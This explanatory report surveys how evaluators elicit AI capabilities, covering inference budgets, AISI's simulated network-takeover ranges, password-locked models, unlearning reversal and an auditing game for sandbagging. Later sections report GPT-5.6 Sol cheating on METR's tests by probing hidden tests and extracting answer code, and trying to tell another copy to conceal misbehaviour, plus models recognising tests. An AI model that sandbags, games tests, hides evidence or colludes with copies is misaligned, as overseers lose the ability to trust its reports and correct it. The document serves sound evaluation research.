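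Evaluators often report scores of this kind. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, says that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one set at least once. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI reported a score of 99.2% within four attempts on a test of analysing compiled software. These figures are useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but they overstate how reliable the model is on a single attempt.

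The formula often fails because attempts are not independent. A model that misunderstands a task once may well misunderstand it every time. On a live system, one attempt can also alert the defenders and make the next less likely to succeed. The formula has to be applied to each task separately and the results averaged afterwards, because an average success rate hides differences between tasks. If a model always solves half of the tasks in a test and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%. From that average, the formula predicts a pass@10 of 99.9%, but the true figure is still 50%.

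Extra attempts only help if someone can tell which one worked. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in succeeded, but someone following a model's advice on a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks. Software can sometimes choose the best attempt. Davidson and colleagues describe a system in which a second model rated 100 answers to a mathematics problem and submitted the one it rated highest. The system had a gain of more than 26, but it cost about 200 times as much to run, and the second model needed some fine-tuning.

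On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, the model can usually see its score as it works, so a scaffold can keep the best result. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr reports that the benefit of extra attempts did not level off as quickly as METR's staff had expected, although a single attempt typically reached a plateau.

Whether ten short attempts work better than one long one depends on the model and the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the two using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse.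 The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, but newer models also benefited less from splitting on the other benchmarks, so they seem to be better at using one long attempt.

The same team let models submit one answer after another within a single attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was right and nine without it. Giving such feedback reasonably imitates hacking or programming, where the computer shows whether something works, but it would overstate a model's ability in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. More attempts also give a model more chances to find a way to cheat, so testers have to check how it succeeded.

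### Larger token budgets

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during an attempt, including its reasoning. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs increases roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. The model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. This pattern comes from cybersecurity and software engineering tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around it. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones evaluators worry about most.

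AISI measured how the token budget affects performance on its narrow cyber tasks, which test individual skills such as finding a flaw in a website. It estimated the models' time horizon, which is the length of task they complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from about two hours to about 14. The higher estimate is less certain because it probably exceeds the length of any task AISI had timed. The longest task in the set used in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* took 12 hours.

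Estimates of progress also depend on the token budget. AISI found that the trend in the best models' time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. AISI had chosen the lower limit to keep results comparable over the years. Without a limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

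A single attempt is affordable even with a large token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each repeated many times. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size cost about twice as much as the one before. Irregular suggests calculating the average cost per success, counting the cost of failed attempts too. This figure should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

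How much a larger budget helps varies a great deal between fields. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets evaluators typically use with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
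| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (benchmark points) |

The gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large. The medical result is harder to explain this way, because its typical budget was tiny and a limit more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computing helps most where a model can search, use tools and check its own work. If so, the steep gains in hacking are a poor guide to how much extra computing would help with written questions about biology. However, the team used one simple scaffold throughout, and a more capable one might have achieved better results with the same number of tokens.

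Larger budgets also make comparisons between models easy to misread. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses a well-known chart of results on an earlier ARC benchmark, in which OpenAI's o3 appeared far ahead of its predecessor o1. Nobody had tested the two models at the same cost per task.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models may be using more tokens because they are completing larger jobs, which would also have cost more with human labour. Rising token use therefore does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming an expensive way to get work done. A model whose costs rose faster than those of the person it replaces would worry an AI company's customers but reassure anyone concerned about misuse. For now, METR (2026) depicts AI performance as rising quickly with spending and then flattening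 sooner than human performance, though it adds that this could change.

### AISI's simulated network attacks

AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses, to test whether a model can keep a long attack going. The best known is The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and usually gets ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

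In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Other models have followed:

| Model | Average steps reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | — | 6 |
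| GPT-5.5 | — | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most cyber-capable US models, by August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The average number of steps shows differences in progress that the count of complete attacks misses. Neither Opus 4.6 nor GLM-5.2 completed an attack, but Opus 4.6 got considerably further on average. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, too few to estimate its true success rate precisely.

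Success on this range depended on the token budget. No model that AISI had tested when it published its findings on computing budgets completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million, which is more than many evaluations allow, would have concluded that none of them could complete the full attack. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off close to the end of the attack.

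These attempts are cheap compared with human work. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. That is a little over $4 for each hour an expert would need for the full attack, which Opus 4.6 never finished. The same number of tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

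A larger computing budget does not fix every failure. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office network before it reached them, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-protected company network because nobody is defending them and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's success that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone has given it access. Harder ranges such as Zero Energy were needed to test whether the leading models could also get through stronger defences.

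### Who gets more out of a model

Developers have a large advantage because they know how they trained the model and how they meant people to run it. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 and looked through its games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, as it does in its own products. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

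OpenAI also had a motive to look, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2%. OpenAI used the new result to argue that Sol could keep up. The comparison was not quite fair, because Opus 5 was scored on ARC Prize's semi-private games and Sol on the public ones. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies could create a parity problem, but that he could accept it if everyone clearly reported the settings and the cost.

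Outside testers are often short of time and money. ARC Prize had a short testing window for Opus 5, so it ran the model on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the individual open-weight models it compared. joelbkr notes that model runs on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, cost at most a few dollars for tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour.

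Yet outsiders have sometimes got far more out of models than the official tests did. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By 18 May, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed an outside entry with 63.1% on the public games, well above the 38.3% that OpenAI reported for Sol two months later. Another team scored 38.1% by giving six agents fixed roles and having them build a working model of each game together. The entrants reported these scores themselves and could study the public games and design a harness around them, whereas OpenAI had changed only general settings.

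Such a harness may contain much of the solution. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which someone had built a harness by hand, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The first score is misleading as a measure of what the model can do on its own, but it may be the more relevant one for misuse if an attacker could build or download similar software for the task. An evaluator who excludes human help would underestimate what such an attacker could do.

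Outsiders have also corrected developers' and each other's assumptions about how to test. AISI and Irregular showed that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual computing budget in cyber tests, and OpenAI adopted half of the outside reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss. On balance, a developer is more likely to get the basic settings right, while a large and varied group of outsiders is more likely to find a technique that nobody at the company has tried. Outside testers who must rediscover the basic settings during a two-week test will have little time for anything else. Developers could prevent this with almost no effort by sharing their recommended scaffold and settings on the first day.

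## What training access reveals that prompting misses

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets do not. Testers use it to look for abilities that a model has but hasn't shown in response to any prompt they have tried. Fine-tuning can also add new abilities. This is useful for imitating an attacker who has the weights, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

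### How a few examples can recover a skill

In supervised fine-tuning, the tester supplies demonstrations, each pairing a task *x* with a good answer *y*. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to that answer, *p*(*y* | *x*), and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Formally, it reduces the sum of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the demonstrations. It may go through the same few demonstrations many times.

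Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts, but no example answers. The model attempts each task, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a programming task, the scorer might run the code and check the output. A tester can therefore use reinforcement learning on tasks that no available expert can do, as long as a person or program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

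If training a model on one correct computer program greatly improves its results on thousands of other programming problems, the model must already have had most of the knowledge needed, because one program contains almost none of it. The training mainly changed when the model uses that knowledge. A prompt could in principle have the same effect, but the tester would have to find the right one, and the model may have learned to answer a whole class of questions badly whatever else the prompt contains. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the search for a prompt by changing the model's response directly.

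### Password-locked models

It is usually hard to tell how well an elicitation method works, because nobody knows what the model could have done. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding skills. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They used the password to measure the hidden skill, then tried to recover the skill without it, as a tester unaware of the password would have to.

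The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters from the DeepSeek and Mistral families, which imitated weaker models from the Pythia family. The four tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Each task had about 3,700 to 15,400 problems.

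A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on the three tasks with longer answers, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Recovering it on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer gives the model more to learn from than a single letter, and is harder to memorise. After training, the models scored about as well as they did with the password on everything except explaining faulty code. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to build the hidden skill for that task, and their demonstrations were probably not good enough to match it.

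Training on demonstrations in one subject often unlocked a model's abilities in others. In mathematics, training on one type of problem recovered as much performance as training on all of them. The effect usually held even when each subject had its own password, though it varied between subjects on MMLU. This is encouraging for testers who can't get demonstrations of a dangerous task and have to use related ones. However, demonstrations from subjects that were not used in the locking were not very effective.

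A lock added at the end of training might be unusually easy to remove. To check, the researchers trained tiny models (18 million parameters) with the lock in place from the start, on an artificial task of applying simple functions in sequence. Removing the lock from these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as removing it from models locked afterwards, but still only a small number.

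Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. The methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

### Knowledge that a developer tried to remove

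Password locks are artificial, but developers have their own reasons to suppress a skill. Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge while leaving the rest of the model intact. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether the knowledge was really gone. They used eight unlearning methods to make 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of change to the model's weights or internal activity.

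The test consisted of multiple-choice questions about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
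| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With Representation Rerouting, changing the model raised the score by 40 points, while the best prompting attack raised it by two. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the method had removed nearly everything. All the fine-tuning used at most 16 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Only Tamper Attack Resistance mostly withstood the training, but its models had trouble producing fluent text, so few people would want to use them.

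Che and colleagues also tested whether changes to a model could predict which prompt attacks would succeed. This matters for closed products, whose users can write prompts but can't change the weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. AISI staff on the team then tried prompt attacks they had kept secret from their co-authors, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65 models. A few steps of training may therefore give a cautious estimate of what the public could find with prompts over a much longer period.

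However, fine-tuning can greatly exaggerate the danger from people who can only write prompts. For Representation Rerouting, it gave 66%, while no prompt attack got beyond 28%. The results of milder changes, such as deleting some of the weights or training on ordinary text, were closer to the success of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used four measurements to predict the worst result from prompts, and the correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when those measurements included changes to the model. This improvement is modest and comes from versions of a single small model. A parallel experiment on refusals involved only nine models and found no clear correlation.

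### A blind test for sandbagging

In the studies of hidden skills and unlearning, the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. Evaluators of a new model don't know whether it is hiding anything, so they could miss something hidden or raise a false alarm. The AISI-led study *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025) tested both risks in a game between two teams of three or four people.

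The red team prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.3 that imitated a related 8-billion-parameter model unless they received a hidden signal. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. The third, Yew, was a small model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

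The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then 80 more in which it could train the models.

| Model | What it really was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | Caught | Missed |
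| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
| Yew | Harmless, weaker than it looked | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

Without training the models, the blue team judged one out of five correctly. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar had learned to reproduce the smaller model's probabilities for each word, so its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weak model. Prompting also misled the team, because some harmless models improved more than Cedar did, even when the prompts had nothing to do with the task.

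Training revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. The team trained it on one correct answer from a stronger model for each of several tests, and its scores improved by large amounts that matched how much it had been holding back. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles, and training it on other tasks didn't change its hacking score, so the team lowered its confidence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration on the hacking puzzles would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The team misjudged Oak because it lacked time, even though it had the access it needed.

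Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals almost to zero, but scores on most tests got worse. Some earlier studies had recovered hidden skills this way, often with training examples much closer to the test. A helpful-only model, one trained not to refuse, can therefore still score below its true ability.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. A developer can train every model on examples of the test tasks before testing that model, without first identifying which ones are sandbagging. In this study, a single demonstration of the relevant task was enough to bring out the hidden performance of both sandbagging models.

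The study included only ten models, five of them from a practice game, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often such testers would be right. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. The red team trained the underperformance in directly, which may have made it harder to detect than sandbagging that a model has to reason its way into. Direct training may also have made the underperformance easier to remove, since a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals might adapt to the training used to remove it.

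### When training finds nothing

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model answer 640 problems in each round, and software chose the 64 best answers for further training. If a model succeeds on one problem in 100, a round will almost certainly include some correct answers. If it succeeds on one in 10,000, a round has only about a 6% chance of including any. In the other rounds, all the chosen answers are wrong, so the training has nothing useful to reinforce.

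Over up to 50 rounds, the method recovered most of the hidden skill in writing code and explaining faulty code, where the imitated weak model was at least sometimes right. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model was very bad, and failed entirely with a model whose locked behaviour was to output random text. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers sped up the training somewhat but didn't change the overall results.

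A model could also deliberately give worse answers than it could. Jang and colleagues built models that did this and resisted reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly restored their performance.

Supervised fine-tuning can work without lucky attempts, but it needs good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password. More of these demonstrations did not close the gap. The researchers note that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of the model. If Claude 3 had skills well beyond its predecessor's, such training might have missed part of them.

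Good demonstrations are hardest to find for the skills that evaluators most want to measure. Nobody can write an example answer to a research problem that no human has solved, and experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer to an open-ended one. Taylor and colleagues add that models trained to reason at length often develop a distinctive style, which demonstrations from another model might disrupt. The model could then score lower after training on the demonstrations than before.

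Greenblatt and colleagues often reached high scores in fewer steps by combining mediocre demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The demonstrations only have to be good enough for the model to succeed occasionally, because reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. This still requires a reliable way to score answers, which exists for hacking puzzles but is much harder to create for laboratory plans.

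### Revealing a skill or teaching one

A higher score after training may mean that the model already had the skill or that it has just learned it. The improvement can also be misleading, as in the auditing game's tic-tac-toe test, where one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The opponent always made the same moves in response, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves.

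Oak's results are harder to interpret because its hidden signal raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 13 percentage points, while the demonstration raised it by about 35. By that measure, sandbagging accounted for little more than a third of the improvement from the demonstration, which may also have taught Oak something about the task, such as how to use the tools. Someone who knew only about the 35-point gain would have greatly overestimated how much ability Oak had been hiding.

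Testers have several ways to tell the two apart, and most of them restrict what the training could have taught:

- They use very few examples. Sixteen steps of training are unlikely to teach a model a whole field of biology, although the strongest attacks in the unlearning study did use biology papers as training material.
- They train on something unrelated or uninformative. Che and colleagues included training on general encyclopedia text. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's own poor answers, and scores still rose slightly on two of four tasks. Those answers can hardly have taught the models much.
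- They check whether the improvement spreads. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, although the question contained nothing about hacking.
- They give the same training to a model that they know is not sandbagging and see how much it improves.

The last check also shows that none of the others is conclusive. The blue team's trusted reference model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks after training on one programming example, so improvement can spread between subjects even when a model isn't sandbagging. Baobab, which was harmless, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which was partly why the team continued to accuse it of sandbagging. Training also improves ordinary models because they often have abilities that nobody has yet brought out.

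How much it matters whether training revealed a skill or added it depends on what the tester wants to know. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if a reasonable prompt can bring it out without supplying the capability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French as a professional would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition suits a closed product, whose users can't train it. For someone who has downloaded the weights, a skill that takes an afternoon of training to add is almost as useful as one the model already had, so the evaluator should count both and report how much training was needed. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model deceived its testers should count only skills it was hiding.

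### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

OpenAI designed its pre-release test of gpt-oss to reveal skills the model already had and to teach it new ones, because the company expected attackers to try both. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning to improve its skills in biology and hacking. They had 264 puzzles for the hacking training.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had placed below its High threshold. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the rest. It scored below the experts' 54% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that skill. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web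 browsing.

That comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger from models already available, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the competing open-weight models, and an attacker could have retrained those too. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level, which comparisons with the previous model would never show.

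An outsider could not have done the same to a closed model, and even with gpt-oss would have lacked several of OpenAI's resources. The team used the training software for OpenAI's own reasoning models, biology data collected internally, and a version of o3 without refusals as a benchmark. It also knew, as someone with only the weights would not have, that OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's original training data. To test the effect, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced. With refusals removed from both, the two did about equally well in biology, so the filtering had apparently made little difference.

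Even so, the test doesn't set a firm upper limit on what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues list their small training sets as a limitation, and they did not try adding the filtered material back through further large-scale training. For hacking, they also tried demonstrations from a stronger OpenAI model and several ways of choosing among repeated answers. None added more than four percentage points, so it is less likely that they missed an easy improvement there.

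METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, did not train the model, but it saw transcripts from an earlier trial on o4-mini. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR made 17, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's account, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth.

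The review improved the test. METR had focused on the laboratory protocol questions because o3 already exceeded the expert scores on the other three biology tests it considered. OpenAI corrected a version of those questions that had overstated models' abilities, and added training data that resembled the questions more closely. Without that extra data, the model's low score would have been weaker evidence of a real limit in its abilities.

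The one urgent recommendation that OpenAI did not fully address was to publish clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Readers can see much of how OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, but not what score would have led it to call the model High. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the text of METR's account, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR was also not asked to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology company that retrained the model for its own work and then published the new weights.

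### Public fine-tuning services

The closest an ordinary outsider can get to training a closed model is using a commercial fine-tuning service. The customer uploads demonstrations or, for reinforcement learning, tasks and a scoring method. The company trains the model on its own computers and gives the customer access to a private version, but not to the weights. The customer may also be able to choose a few settings, but the company decides which models and training methods to offer.

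Providers have good reason to screen the training that customers do through their services. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on as few as ten examples overcame the safeguards of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Outside researchers have also used these services to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. A provider can inspect the uploaded examples before training and test the finished model before the customer gets it. OpenAI's service automatically checks whether the new model still refuses what it should. Such checks are there to prevent the removal of refusals. They protect the public, but they also stop a tester from doing what Wallace and colleagues did.

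OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its published schedule, organisations that had never used the service lost the ability to start training jobs in May 2026, those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model lost it in July, and the remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its standard interface, along with every version that customers have trained from them. Neither the researchers who published findings about those versions nor their critics will then have an ordinary way to repeat the experiments.

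OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already fallen well behind its best models. One customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only GPT-4.1 models were available for supervised training and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Tessl, a software company, reported that OpenAI would not add new models. An outsider therefore can't use the service to train GPT-6 Astra, the model whose dangerous capabilities are of most interest. Tessl also reported that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A tester would need to check which versions those services cover, because a result for an older or smaller Claude is weak evidence about Mythos 5.

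If a tester trains a model through one of these services and a dangerous skill appears, that is strong evidence that the model already had the skill, though the training may have taught it. If nothing appears, the tester has learned much less. The provider may have rejected the most relevant examples, or filters may still be blocking the trained model's answers. The available training method may not suit the task, as when a tester has no good demonstrations and the service doesn't allow reinforcement learning. The tester may also be unable to train the model for long enough or to see in detail what the training changed. Che and colleagues could try several fine-tuning settings on each model and keep the one that recovered the most knowledge, but doing this through a service that charges for every job is expensive.

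With an open-weight model, a tester can remove most of these obstacles, although repeating OpenAI's gpt-oss test exactly would also require the company's internal training software and data. With the strongest closed models, the developer has to either give the tester special training access or run the training for the tester. If the developer runs it, the tester can choose the examples and see the scores, but has to trust the developer's account of how hard it tried.

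## What reasoning traces and model internals add

Testers who have only a score know how well a model did but not why. Some of the explanation may be in the text the model writes while it works, and some in the numbers its network computes. Companies usually keep both from the public, and outside evaluators have so far had more access to the text than to the numbers.

### What raw reasoning shows a tester

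When a model gives a vague answer to a virology question, its raw chain of thought may show whether it had trouble with the biology or withheld details as too dangerous.

Developers use models' reasoning to check their own tests for refusals and sandbagging. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and half-hearted help, and for signs that Opus had considered any of these. A researcher then reviewed the transcripts that raised suspicion of sandbagging and found no explicit case. Anthropic warned that the check could easily miss subtle underperformance that Opus never put into words.

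Such a check would hardly be possible without the reasoning. OpenAI notes that many severely harmful actions would be obvious even without it, but that a poor test result looks much the same whether the model lacked the ability or held back.

Reasoning traces also help expose cheating that test results can miss, such as when a program passes every test by exploiting a flaw in the tests. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), simple monitoring of the chain of thought was enough to detect and catalogue such behaviour in METR's evaluations.

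Public users usually see at most a summary of a model's reasoning. A summary is meant to help them follow the answer, so it may well leave out a passing doubt about whether the task is real, and they can't tell what is missing. Having no access to the reasoning is worse. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, it could see that model's reasoning but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it couldn't compare how often suspicion of a test appeared in each and used the older GPT-5.5 instead.

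### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation in which cheating made the main result almost impossible to interpret. OpenAI had given METR API access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, whose name suggests that it lacked some safeguards. METR could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its Codex coding software, updated answers to a questionnaire about risks, other benchmark scores and information about incidents inside the company.

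METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate, using software tasks of different lengths. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

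The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but Sol might have managed some of those tasks. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a loophole, and the result is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. A tester who never noticed the cheating would have reported this highest figure. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that would have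 been especially informative.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, would not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgment on the other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well be right, but it makes the verdict much less independent than a measurement of METR's own would have been. (OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text.)

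METR drew some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Since OpenAI had detected and reported these, METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought, because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down.

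A better-behaved successor could therefore be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade the monitors instead of really improving. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine which happened, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't see which behaviours the company's monitors caught during training or how the company responded.

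### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness threatens any test, because a model that recognises one may behave better than it would in real use or hide what it can do. Evaluators usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested:

| Tester and setting | Model | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, simulated AI safety research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% |
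| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% |
| OpenAI, simulated internal coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research, tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |

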